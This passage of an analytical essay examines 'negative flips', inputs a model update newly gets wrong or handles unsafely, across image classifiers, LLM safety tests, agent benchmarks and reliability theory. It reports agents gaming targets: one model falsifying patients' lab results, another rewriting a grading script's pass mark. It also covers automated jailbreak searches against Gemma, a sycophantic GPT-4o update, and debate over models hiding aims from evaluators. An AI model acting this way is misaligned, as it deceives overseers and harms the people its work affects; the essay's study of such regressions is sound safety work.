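Developers may also want a model to decline questions it can't answer, for example when a picture doesn't contain the information asked for. Training a model to abstain tends to make it decline some questions it used to answer correctly. The single-author preprint *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* describes ReFrain, a method that avoids this by leaving the answering model unchanged and adding a veto.

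1. The developer freezes the model, which answers multiple-choice questions about images. One of the options is always "none of the above".
2. A simple classifier learns to estimate from the model's logits, at the moment it starts its answer, whether the question can be answered at all.
3. On a separate set of labelled questions, the developer finds the highest threshold at which the veto destroys no correct answers, or no more than a chosen share.
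4. In use, if the classifier's score is below the threshold, the system replaces the model's answer with "none of the above". Otherwise the answer stands.

The limit on lost answers in the third step is the same condition, NFR ≤ C, that Xie and colleagues had to turn into a penalty because training could not enforce it. A threshold is a single number set after training, so the developer can choose one that satisfies the condition exactly on the questions used to set it, and can change it later without retraining. However, the veto can never correct a wrong answer to an answerable question.

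The main test used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, with 5,626 answerable items and 5,052 that had no valid answer.

| Method | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Unanswerable items correctly declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the veto | – | – | 54.6% |
| Veto, no losses allowed | 0 | 0 | 61.9% |
| Veto, losses of up to 0.5% allowed | 8 | 0 | 74.1% |
| Veto, losses of up to 1% allowed | 70 | 0 | 82.9% |
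| Same classifier with its default threshold | 298 | 0 | 92.2% |
| Ordinary abstention training | 140 | 33 | 87.5% |

The limit holds exactly only for the questions the developer used to set the threshold. With a 1% limit, the actual loss on the test items was 1.24%. Two other models still lost two and four correct answers, respectively, under the strictest setting.

For the strictest setting, the developer chose a threshold no higher than the lowest score of any correct answer in 183 groups of related images. A new group therefore loses a correct answer only if one of its correct answers scores lower still. If the new group comes from the same source, it is no more likely than any of the other 183 to contain the lowest score, so the risk is at most 1 in 184. This limit does not apply to images from another source.

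A further test used new science diagrams, after the model and thresholds had been fixed. Both the strictest setting and the 0.5% setting kept all 836 of the model's correct answers, and the 0.5% setting raised correct abstentions from 21.7% to 66.1%. But ordinary abstention training reached 71.0%, lost only four correct answers and corrected five wrong ones. The veto's advantage over retraining was therefore large in the earlier test but doubtful in this one. The method has so far worked only on multiple-choice questions that include an option to decline. In free text, the developer would also have to decide what the system should write in place of a vetoed answer.

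### Hosted models that change without notice

These methods all need access to the model's weights or at least its logits. People who use a model through a company's servers usually have neither, and the company can replace the model without changing its name. Cacioli cites a study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou that compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023. GPT-4's accuracy at deciding whether a number is prime fell from 84% to 51%, which is close to chance. By the lower bound in the first section, at least 33% of the questions must have been negative flips, or about 39% of those GPT-4 had answered correctly in March.

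A drop this large is visible in the average, but a user who wants to detect smaller losses has to collect answers before the update, because the old version may be unavailable afterwards. In practice, this means keeping a fixed set of questions that matter to the user, asking each one several times, storing the answers and repeating this at intervals. Cacioli recommends at least three answers per question. That may be enough to compare whole subjects, such as physics or law, but it is too few to judge a single question reliably. If a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly, all three answers will be right one time in eight, and an ordinary result in the next round would then look like a loss even if the model had not changed.

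## Successor models that behave less safely than their predecessors

A safety negative flip is an input that the old model handled safely and the new model handles unsafely. With "safe" in place of "right", it fits the same two-by-two table as any other negative flip, and the identity and bounds from the first section still hold. The difficulty is deciding what counts as safe. Test photographs come with correct labels, but a language model's answer is safe or unsafe only according to some rule, which someone has to apply. Attacks on image classifiers avoid this problem, because a classifier either keeps the correct label under attack or loses it.

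### Robustness negative flips in image classifiers

An attacker can often make an image classifier fail by changing every pixel too slightly for a person to notice. Developers counter this with adversarial training, in which an attack alters each training image to raise the loss and the network learns to label the altered image correctly. The robust error is the share of test images that an attack makes the model misclassify by changing them within a fixed limit.

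*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* defines a robustness negative flip as an image on which the attack fails against the old model and succeeds against the new one. The attack runs separately against each model, because a change to the image that fools one model may not fool the other. The rate of these flips, like the NFR, is a share of all test images. A failed attack doesn't prove that no damaging change exists, so the old model may also have been vulnerable on some of these images.

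The researchers compared every pair of seven published CIFAR-10 classifiers, all trained to resist attack, on 2,000 test images. Even when the new model was more robust, roughly 2% to 6% of the images were robustness negative flips. In one update, the robust error fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, but 6.30% of the images were negative flips, so 7.2% must have gone from failure to success under attack. If the two models' failures under attack were independent, about 24% of the images would have been negative flips. The observed rate is 27% of that, the same relative NFR as for ordinary errors in the update from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50.

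To reduce both kinds of flip, the researchers adapted focal distillation.

1. The developer starts from a replacement model that is already trained and more robust than the old one, and keeps a frozen copy of it as a teacher.
2. For each training image, an attack produces an altered version that raises the total loss.
3. The network then trains on the altered image with three loss terms: the classification loss, a penalty for departing from the frozen copy, and a penalty for departing from the old model.

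The total loss is

loss = γ × L + α × D(new, frozen copy) + β × [old model right] × D(new, old model),

where L is the classification loss, D is the squared distance between logits that focal distillation uses, and the bracket is 1 if the old model labels the altered image correctly and 0 otherwise. The three weights add up to 1. Here the base weight α pulls the new model towards the better replacement instead of the old model, which has influence only where it withstood the attack.

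The table gives averages over the ten updates that the paper examines closely. In each update, the new model was more accurate and more robust than the old one, and at least 3% of the images were robustness negative flips.

| Training after choosing the replacement | Error | NFR | Robust error | Robustness NFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1% | 2.9% | 39.2% | 4.9% |
| Focal distillation | 7.4% | 1.3% | 54.3% | 16.0% |
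| Focal distillation on altered images | 9.5% | 1.7% | 43.6% | 7.1% |
| Robustness-congruent training | 10.4% | 1.9% | 39.5% | 4.7% |

Robustness-congruent training lowered the robustness negative flip rate by an average of 0.18 percentage points, or about four images in 2,000, and raised it in three of the ten updates. Its main benefit was reducing ordinary negative flips by a third without making the model easier to attack.

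Focal distillation had the lowest error and the lowest NFR, but it more than tripled robustness negative flips. In the worst case, it cut error from 12.89% to 5.35% while robust error rose from 40.65% to 84.05%. A developer who checked only accuracy and ordinary negative flips would have picked this model as the best of the four. Focal distillation trains on unaltered images, which probably weakened the robustness the replacement had learned from adversarial training.

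The paper also proves that capping the loss on examples the old model got right does not slow learning in the long run. As the number of training examples n grows, the gap between the trained model and the best model that respects the cap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the same rate as without a cap. The proof assumes that the training data are independent of the old model, but in practice the old model has often learned from the same examples. The researchers say a more complicated proof could avoid this assumption.

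### When a changed answer is a regression

Developers of language models sometimes change the rule a model is trained to follow. OpenAI used to train its models to judge each request and either comply fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes the weakness of this approach. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave full technical details for setting off pyrotechnics from a distance when the request sounded neutral, but refused a slightly more suspicious request for the same information.

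For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to safe completions, which means training the model to judge its own answer. The new policy on wrongdoing asks whether an answer would make harmful action materially easier. A question about the most effective methods of car thieves may now get a broad overview of well-known tactics, where the old policy would have required a refusal. If the user states an intention to cause harm, the model should still decline. During training, each answer earns

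reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. Suppose a detailed answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a general overview scores 0.6 and 1, and a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.6 and 0.1, so the model learns to give the overview. A refusal that explains itself and suggests a harmless alternative also earns more than a bare one.

Suppose o3 refuses the question about car thieves and GPT-5 answers it with the overview. This is a safety negative flip under the old policy but not under the new one, which counts both responses as safe. For the neutrally worded request about pyrotechnics, GPT-5 withholds the details that o3 gave. This is a positive flip under the new policy but a needless refusal under the old one.

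A count of safety negative flips has to judge both versions' answers by the same safety rule. If an answer is a flip under the developer's old rule but not under its new one, the developer has changed its policy. If it is a flip under both, the model has become less safe on that prompt under either rule. The old rule can still matter to users. If a school chose a model because it refused all questions about crime, an update that makes it answer some of them is a regression in the software sense, even if every new answer is harmless, because the school has lost a behavior it relied on.

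GPT-5 is safer than o3 by OpenAI's new rule. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, an AI grader found that GPT-5's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than o3's for requests with unclear intent and 10 points higher for malicious ones. The grader used the policy GPT-5 was trained on, which favours GPT-5. Ratings by human reviewers are better evidence, because the reviewers never saw the policy. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of GPT-5's answers and 85% of o3's as safe. Up to 10% of the prompts could still be safety negative flips, where o3 answered safely and GPT-5 didn't, but Yuan and colleagues don't report how many were.

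Harmful text that a user supplies for a harmless task is another disputed case. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) combined 1,357 harmful texts with nine tasks such as translating, polishing and summarising. They counted a response as harmful if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged it. GPT-4 Turbo produced harmful responses in 21.7% of cases and the much later GPT-5.2 in 35.5%, so by this rule at least 13.8% of the 12,213 combinations are safety negative flips.

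Chu and colleagues defend the rule by analogy with human translators, who are expected under their professional code to refuse material that could harm the public. But someone who moderates an online forum may need a translation to tell whether a message is a threat, and a faithful translation of a threat will usually be threatening too. The classifier also matched human judgement only about 80% of the time. The increase in harmful responses was uneven. For texts about violence, the average number of tasks out of nine that led to a harmful response rose from 1.6 to 7.3, while for sexual texts it fell from 3.7 to 2.8.

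Smaller updates can also make a model less safe. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo gave harmful responses about two percentage points more often than the preview version before it. The 0125 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them about four and a half points more often than its predecessor, 1106.

### Agents under pressure to meet a target

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, for example by running commands on a computer, so it can do harm without anyone asking it to. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) introduces ODCV-Bench, which tests for this in 40 simulated jobs, each with rules, a performance target and a way to reach the target by breaking the rules. In one job, the agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and has to invite at least 50 a day, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify.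 MiniMax M2.7, one of the models tested, changed the laboratory results of the other 25 so that they qualified.

Every job comes in two versions. One orders the agent to reach the target, and the other only describes the target and what depends on it. This gives 80 runs per model. Four language models grade each run from 0 to 5, where 3 or more means a deliberate violation, and the run's score is the median grade. The four graders are also among the models tested, but their grades of their own runs are excluded.

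Li and colleagues ran the same 40 jobs on nine models and their predecessors from 2025. The violation rate rose in four families and fell in five. In the table, the 95% interval for each change comes from resampling the jobs. The last column applies the bounds from the first section and is approximate because a few runs failed for technical reasons.

| Update | Violations, old → new | Change in points (95% interval) | Possible safety negative flips, share of runs |
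|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% → 62.8% | +22.8 (11.3 to 34.8) | 23% to 60% |
| GPT-5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% → 21.2% | +14.9 (4.9 to 26.2) | 15% to 21% |
| Qwen3-30B to Qwen3.6-27B | 39.2% → 43.8% | +4.5 (−11.8 to 21.2) | 5% to 44% |
| Kimi K2 (0905) to K2.6 | 32.5% → 33.8% | +1.2 (−11.2 to 15.0) | 1% to 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% → 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) | none |
| GLM-4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% → 25.0% | −5.4 (−20.0 to 9.3) | 0% to 25% |
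| MiniMax M2 to M2.7 | 42.5% → 35.9% | −6.6 (−15.0 to 1.8) | 0% to 36% |
| Qwen3-Max to Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% → 28.8% | −6.7 (−22.3 to 9.6) | 0% to 29% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro to 3.1 Pro | 55.6% → 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to 2.3) | 0% to 44% |

Only the increases for Grok and GPT clearly exceed sampling noise. GPT-5.5 broke the rules in 17 runs and GPT-5.1 in about five, so GPT-5.5 must have broken them in at least about 12 runs where its predecessor did not. For Gemini, anywhere from none to all of the new version's 35 violations could have come in runs where the old version kept the rules. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations and therefore no negative flips, but no violations in 40 jobs is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 9% on new jobs of the same kind.

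The rise for GPT may be somewhat overstated. The results exclude GPT-5.5's verdicts on its own runs, while all four graders apparently judged GPT-5.1's runs. Including GPT-5.5's own verdicts would lower its violations from 17 to 14 and shrink the rise to about 11 points. The same correction would reduce the rise for Grok 4.20 from 22.8 points to about 19. Nobody checked the grades by hand, although in 96.5% of cases at least three of the four graders agreed on whether a run was a violation.

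The intervals also don't account for variation between repeated runs. Each model did each version of a job once, at temperature zero, so the results don't show how often the same model would behave differently on a second attempt at a higher temperature. Some of the flips may be due to this variation.

Li and colleagues count flips between models of different sizes in two families, but not between old and new versions. Between the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss and the 120-billion-parameter one, 10 of 80 runs went from safe to unsafe and 4 went the other way. Between Qwen3.6-27B and the larger Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, 1 run got worse and 13 got better. In both pairs, the number of runs that got worse is close to the minimum the two violation rates allow. If updates behave like changes of size, the lower bounds in the table are closer to the truth than the upper bounds.

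The larger gpt-oss model sometimes did worse because it was more capable. One task required 85% of students to pass. The smaller model ran the grading script, got 71% and stopped. The larger one read the script, found that it could change the pass mark, and tried other values until every student passed. With Qwen, the extra ability helped. The smaller model left a scan out of a patient's tests to stay within a budget, while the larger one saw that the symptoms could mean an emergency, ordered the scan and missed the cost target.

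When Li and colleagues had the newer GPT model, GPT-5.5, grade its own runs, it still recognised 14 of its 17 violations as unethical. It broke the rules more often when it was only encouraged to meet the target (25.0% of runs) than when it was required to (17.5%). Li and colleagues suggest that a blunt demand can make the conflict with the rules easier for a model to notice.

A flip rate does not measure how serious the violations are. GLM's violation rate fell by only about five points, well within the noise, but the average grade of its runs fell from 1.96 to 0.92, a clear improvement. GPT's violation rate rose by more than the noise, but the rise in its average grade, from 0.39 to 0.71, was within the noise.

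### Fresh attacks and old attacks on Gemma

The results of attack-based tests depend on whether the attacks were designed for the old model or the new one. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, compared four generations of Google's open Gemma models, with 7, 9, 12 and 31 billion parameters. An automated search started from 400 published harmful requests, changed their wording and disguise over 200 rounds, and kept the most successful version of each type. Mitra ran the search three times per model. An attack counted as successful if a small language model judged the answer harmful and not a refusal.

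| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh attacks: harmful answer | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Fresh attacks: no refusal | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
| Fresh attacks on cybercrime: harmful answer | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Fresh attacks on misinformation: harmful answer | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |
| The 400 original requests: harmful answer | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

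Gemma 3 was the least safe generation and Gemma 4 the safest. All three searches against Gemma 3 had higher success rates than any search against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. With only three searches per model, however, even a perfect separation would arise by chance one time in ten, and Mitra does not claim statistical significance. The first version of the paper did claim it, and also counted every answer that was not a refusal as a successful attack, which doubled or tripled the rates. Under that method, harmless partial answers from models trained to give safe completions would count as failures.

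The bounds apply to the 400 original requests, which every generation received in the same form, but not to the fresh attacks, because the search produces different prompts for each model. The share of harmful answers rose by 6.1 points from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, so at least 24 of the original requests must be safety negative flips.

Mitra also tested each generation with attacks developed against the others. Attacks from other generations succeeded against Gemma 3 only 4.5% to 6.7% of the time, while attacks designed for it succeeded 33.7% of the time. Testing the update from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 with the old attacks would have shown the success rate falling from 19.0% to under 7%, wrongly suggesting that the model had become safer. The definition of a robustness negative flip avoids this mistake by requiring new attacks for each model.

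A successor model can also resist attacks better overall but worse in one category. From Gemma 2 to Gemma 4, the success rate of fresh attacks fell from 19.0% to 12.3%, but for misinformation it rose from 16.7% to 52.8%. The figure for Gemma 4 varied widely between searches, and the grading is uncertain because a larger model confirmed only 34 of 46 answers that the small judge had labeled harmful.

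Mitra suspects that Gemma 3 became less safe because it was the first generation to accept images, which required substantial design changes. But Gemma 4 accepts images too and was the safest. Mitra notes that changes in the training data or safety training could also explain the result.

### The same prompts for two generations of multimodal models

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) compared an older and a newer model from each of four commercial families on the same 726 adversarial prompts. Half of the prompts were text alone, and the other half combined the same requests with images. Human raters scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it. The table gives the share of successful attacks from the paper's appendix.

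| Update | All prompts | With images | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 9% → 27% | 30% → 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 5% → 19% | 12% → 20% |
| Pixtral 12B to Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 61% → 50% | 63% → 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus to Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 47% → 35% | 31% → 33% |

The paper's main text and appendix give different attack success rates for the older models. The main text gives 6.7% with images and 4.3% with text only for GPT-4o, and less than 3% for both on Claude Sonnet 3.5. The appendix is more likely to be right, because only its figures match the changes that Ford and colleagues report, and because they write that text-only prompts were more effective against the older models. In both sets of figures, attacks succeeded more often against the newer GPT and Claude models and less often against the newer Pixtral. Only the appendix figures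 show an improvement for Qwen, since the main text gives a success rate of about 34% for attacks on both versions.

If the rates are shares of prompts, GPT had safety negative flips on at least 18% of the 363 prompts, or about 65, when images were included. With text alone, attacks succeeded less often against GPT-5 than against GPT-4o, so flips could have occurred on anywhere from none to 26% of the prompts.

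Seventeen people rated the older models and twelve rated the newer ones, so a stricter second group could have raised the later rates. But a stricter group would have pushed the rates up for all four families, and two of them improved.

A change of policy is harder to rule out. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused less often than their predecessors, and the success rate apparently counts any answer that a rater found even mildly harmful. The partial answers that OpenAI now trains its models to give could therefore count as successful attacks. This may be one reason GPT-5 does worse than its predecessor here but better in OpenAI's own tests. Two other reasons are that OpenAI compared it with o3 instead of GPT-4o, and used ordinary ChatGPT prompts instead of prompts that professional testers had written to break the model.

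### Regressions that developers report themselves

Developers, unlike outsiders, can separate the effect of a new safety method from the other changes in an update. Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training, with one learning to refuse and the other to give safe completions. The safe-completion model was safer on requests with unclear intent and about equally safe on malicious ones. But a footnote reports that on malicious requests about illicit activities, it gave slightly more unsafe answers than the refusal model did.

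*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes the extra failures as less serious than the ones they replaced. A language model that graded the severity of unsafe answers placed more of them in the two lower levels after safe-completion training. Human reviewers, using their own judgement, rated a third fewer answers as clearly unsafe. The shift was larger between the released models o3 and GPT-5. On 620 prompts about dangerous biology, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. A plain count of safety negative flips would give a vague hint the same weight as a set of working instructions.

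A developer's own tests can also miss a regression. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, even encouraging anger and impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI later said that its evaluations had generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update had liked it. Some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the checks before release measured flattery.

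## Whether a safe predecessor is a reason to trust its successor

When a model has behaved safely for a year, people tend to expect the same of its successor.

1. The developer trained the old model to be safe, inspected it and found it safe.
2. The new model descends from the old one, or comes from a repeat of the same training.
3. The new model's average safety score is no worse.
4. Therefore the new model is safe wherever the old one was.

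The conclusion amounts to saying that the update causes no safety negative flips. It doesn't follow, even if every premise is true.

An inspection covers a limited set of inputs, so "found safe" is already weaker than "safe".

A model derived from an older one can still get inputs wrong that the older one got right. These negative flips appeared after both retraining and fine-tuning, in tests on photographs and short texts. Extending this to refusals is an inference, but the flips occur because equally good networks fail on different inputs, and that isn't specific to photographs.

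The average score limits the number of flips only through the bounds in the first section. If the unsafe rate stays the same or falls, anywhere from none to all of the new model's failures can be safety negative flips, as long as the old model was safe at least as often as the new model is unsafe.

The inference would be valid with the added premise that the new model is unsafe only on inputs where the old model was also unsafe. Bansal and colleagues call this condition global compatibility. It would make the premises about descent and averages unnecessary, and the only way to check it is to compare the two models input by input.

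### A million inputs

Suppose the old model is unsafe on 100 of a million inputs and the new one on 50. The failure rate has halved, but anywhere from none to all 50 of the new model's failures could be on inputs that the old model handled safely.

| Overlap between the two models' failures | Old failures repaired | Old failures kept | New failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new model fails only where the old one did | 50 | 50 | 0 |
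| Overlap as between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 | 64 | 36 | 14 |
| The two models fail independently | 100 | 0 | 50 |

The middle row uses the relative NFR of 27% from the update between those two image classifiers. It is only an illustration, because their error rates were above 25% and the ratio may be quite different for failures this rare. The last row assumes that the new model's 50 failures fall at random. Each would then have a one in 10,000 chance of matching an old failure, so almost certainly all 50 would be new. Two very safe models therefore share failures only if something makes them fail alike, unlike two mediocre classifiers, which share many errors by chance.

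Random testing would hardly detect any of this. In a random sample of 10,000 inputs, the old model would fail once on average and the new one half a time. The old model would get through the whole sample without a failure 37% of the time and the new one 61% of the time, so a developer could easily see no failures from either. To be 95% confident that a model fails on fewer than 100 in a million inputs, the developer needs about 30,000 random inputs without a failure. The new model fails at half that rate, but it would still pass such a test only 22% of the time. At failure rates this low, it is hard to establish even that the new model is no worse on average.

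### What an old record is worth

The old model's good record may justify some confidence that the new one seldom fails, but it guarantees nothing about particular inputs. Reliability engineers have worked out how much confidence a predecessor's record justifies for equipment such as emergency shutdown systems in nuclear reactors.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, start from an assessor who believes that the replacement is no worse than the old system. They write c for the assessor's confidence in that belief and measure reliability by the chance that a system fails on a random demand. If the old system's failure rate is known to be p, then before any test of the new one

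expected failure rate of the new system ≤ 1 − c × (1 − p).

If the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one (c = 1), the limit equals the old rate. But with 99% confidence and an old system that fails once in 10,000 demands, the limit is 1.01%, about a hundred times the old rate. The assessor hasn't said how much worse the new system could be in the remaining 1% of cases, so a cautious calculation has to include the possibility that it always fails.

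Tests of the new system change the result quickly. A formula that Littlewood and colleagues restate from earlier work gives the worst expected failure rate after n tests without a failure:

[c × p(1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − c) × z(1 − z)ⁿ] / [c × (1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − c) × (1 − z)ⁿ],

where z is whichever failure rate makes the result largest. The new system may have that rate if it is worse than the old one. For an old failure rate of 0.01%, the formula gives these values.

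| Confidence that the new system is no worse | No tests | 100 clean tests | 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.0% | 0.014% | 0.010% |
| 90% | 10.0% | 0.049% | 0.014% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 0.29% | 0.038% |

The predecessor's record is useful because, without it, 1,000 failure-free tests would justify only the claim, at 95% confidence, that the new system's failure rate is below about 0.3%. But the record counts for little until the new system has passed tests of its own, and after that the assessor's initial confidence matters far less.

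Littlewood and colleagues also warn against taking beliefs about the old system as the starting point for the new one and then updating them with test results. This is too optimistic, even if the assessor is certain that the new software is better. Suppose the old system had a 90% chance of being perfect and a 10% chance of failing one time in ten. A thousand clean tests would all but rule out the fault. Suppose the new system has the same 90% chance of being perfect, but would otherwise fail one time in a thousand. The new system is better, yet a thousand clean tests leave a 4% chance that it has the fault, because rarer failures are harder to catch.

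*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) makes a similar calculation for self-driving vehicles. If it is certain that version B is no worse than version A, the miles A has driven without a fatality count as miles for B. If confidence that B is no worse is 80%, B still needs a great many miles of its own, even after A has driven 69 million.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much old evidence counts after conditions change. In its example, a car has driven safely through the winter and continues into summer in the same city. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse and wants to show that the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 traffic scenarios. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then count for as much as about 120 summer ones. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios,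 the winter record raises the assessor's confidence that the car meets the target from 84.4% to about 89.9%, and a longer winter record would add little. The example changes only the driving conditions, and the paper leaves software updates to future work, so evidence from before a model update could well count for less.

All of these results are calculated from assumed beliefs, and for language models it is hard to justify a value for c, the probability that the new version is no worse than the old one. Li and colleagues tested nine model families under pressure to meet targets. The newer version broke the rules less often in five families and more often in four, though only two of those four increases were clearly larger than the noise. This evidence alone would put c between about 56% and 78%, depending on whether the other two increases are counted as real. Confidence also falls over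 a series of updates. If each update has an independent 90% chance of being no worse than the last, the chance that none of seven updates is worse than the one before it is about 48%.

Even complete certainty that the new system fails no more often than the old one would leave open where it fails.

### The white-box argument

The best case against worrying about successors comes from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who think AI in general will be easy to control. Belrose set out what she calls the white-box argument in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She and Pope developed it later that year in "AI is easy to control", which puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. A human brain is a black box to other people, who can change its behaviour only by rewarding, punishing or persuading its owner. Developers can read every weight of a neural network and calculate how a small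 change to each would alter the output. They also control what the model sees, and they can reset it and repeat an experiment exactly.

According to the essay, this access also deals with hidden bad intentions, because training would take the parts of the network that a secret plot needs and reuse them to improve performance. The essay extends this argument to later models: "each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next generation". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, quotes this passage in the comments on *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, a reply by fellow researcher Byrnes (2023).

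Applied to updates, the argument is that a negative flip surprises a developer only if nobody looks for it. The developer can inspect the successor's weights just as it could inspect the predecessor's, and it now also has a tested training recipe, a collection of known hard cases, and the old model itself. It can easily find candidate flips by running both models on the same requests and examining those where one refuses and the other complies, without knowing the correct answers in advance. Sam Marks, who is considerably more worried than Belrose and Pope, agrees in the same comments that access to the weights and control over training are real advantages that people don't have with one another.

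Byrnes accepts that developers can see and adjust everything, but argues that this is not the same as understanding it. If a language model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, satisfactorily explaining why it didn't answer "banana" might take decades, whereas aeroplane designers can probably explain quickly why a plane tends to pitch left in thin air. Kaj Sotala, another commenter, expects researchers to have rigorous tools for such questions in less than ten years. Neither estimate is based on a measurement, but they matter here because the value of inspecting the successor depends on how well the inspectors can interpret what they see.

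Training can shape the successor's behaviour directly, even if no one understands the weights, but it acts on the inputs the developer has chosen. Belrose writes that to internalise a goal is to keep pursuing it in new situations, so "goal-internalization is a generalization problem". Negative flips raise the same problem, because a successor that passes every check its predecessor passed may still behave differently on an input that nobody checked.

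Inspections of some future systems could go out of date faster. Byrnes expects powerful AI to keep changing its weights as it works, as a brain does. Experiments on such a system would be open to question as soon as it learned something new, because it would then be a successor to the system the developer tested. Belrose replies that developers can let the system learn in various environments as part of their experiments and check the result. That would show how such systems tend to change, though the copy in use would still go through experiences of its own.

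Byrnes also objects that the essay treats today's language models as evidence about future AI, which developers may train quite differently. Belrose says the argument doesn't depend on this and holds wherever developers adjust the weights directly. If she is right, developers can also inspect a new kind of successor, but the old model's record would be even weaker evidence about it.

Whether each generation can help control the next depends on how strong the control is. Greenblatt thinks this works if each generation can make sure that the next has the intended aims. It may fail if each generation can only monitor the next closely enough to prevent disasters while using it for work. His counterexample is a series of models that all conceal their real aims and turn on people once their tasks become too hard for a human to check. Every model before that point would have a clean record. Marks,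 who says this is probably his main disagreement with the essay, asks for a concrete argument that control carries over from one generation to the next.

Marks argues that a clean record might end abruptly, because training rewards a model for tricking its evaluators only once the model is capable enough to trick them well. A weaker predecessor could never have shown the fault. The argument is about future systems, but Li and colleagues observed something similar on a small scale, when a larger model rewrote a pass mark that its smaller relative had left alone.

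The white-box argument gives a good reason to expect that developers can make a successor safe and check that it is, because they can examine its weights. The same reasoning would apply to a model with no predecessor. It therefore supports trusting a successor after inspecting it, but not skipping the inspection because its predecessor was safe.

### Flips that are chance, borderline or few

One objection is that many negative flips mean very little, because some are accidents of training and others occur on inputs the old model barely got right. This is true to some extent, and many safety flips probably involve requests on which careful people would disagree.

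But easy inputs flip too, and attributing flips to chance isn't very reassuring. Suppose one training run in ten produces a model that gives dangerous advice on a certain input. Even if the old model gave safe advice, the new one still has a 10% chance of giving dangerous advice. If flips are accidents, some of the old model's safe answers were accidents too, so its record is a worse guide to its successor. The objection that flips are due to chance is stronger when answers are sampled, because testing each version once can show a flip even when the probability of each answer hasn't changed.

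A second objection is that a successor's failure rate limits its rate of safety negative flips, because every such flip is a failure of the successor. A successor that fails on one input in a million can have at most one flip per million inputs. But a developer can learn the failure rate only by testing the successor, and showing at 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million random inputs without a failure. The bound also doesn't limit the damage each flip does. And a small failure rate can still produce many failures. For example, a service that answers a billion requests a day with 50 failures per million gives 50,000 unsafe answers a day.

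### Holding the successor to the old behaviour

Developers can also train the successor to reproduce the old model's good behaviour, which has greatly reduced negative flips in experiments. When Yan and colleagues retrained the same network with focal distillation, the relative NFR was about 11% both on ImageNet and on the photographs of plant and animal species. If the same ratio held in the million-input example, five or six of the new model's 50 failures would be on inputs that the old model handled safely, instead of 14.

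Backward-compatible training may not preserve a predecessor's safety in its successor. The results are for photographs from the same source as the training data, and the protection against negative flips may not extend to unusual requests or to resistance to attack, which focal distillation weakened. No training method described so far has eliminated negative flips while also improving the model.

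Training a new model to imitate the old one can also pass on the old model's faults, which matters more for safety than for ordinary accuracy. In the million-input example, a perfect copy of the old model would have no negative flips but would repeat all 100 of its failures.

| Successor | Failures per million | Safety negative flips |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the old model | 100 | 0 |
| Untreated new model, failures independent of the old ones | 50 | 50 |
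| New model that fails on half of the old failures and nothing else | 50 | 0 |

The third row is the goal, but developers can aim for it only on faults they already know about. Giving extra weight to the old model's correct answers requires knowing which answers were correct, and when a fault is undetected, the old model's bad answers look correct.

An old fault can do less harm than a new one because people learn to work around familiar faults, as the workers in Bansal and colleagues' game did. This is a good argument for keeping old behaviour when people know its faults, but nobody has learned to avoid an undetected fault. A developer with good reason to suspect hidden faults in the old model should therefore rely less on imitating that model and more on new tests, and accept more flips on harmless inputs. How far to go is a matter of judgement, since nobody has measured how often distillation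 passes on undetected safety faults.

### Severity and deliberate attackers

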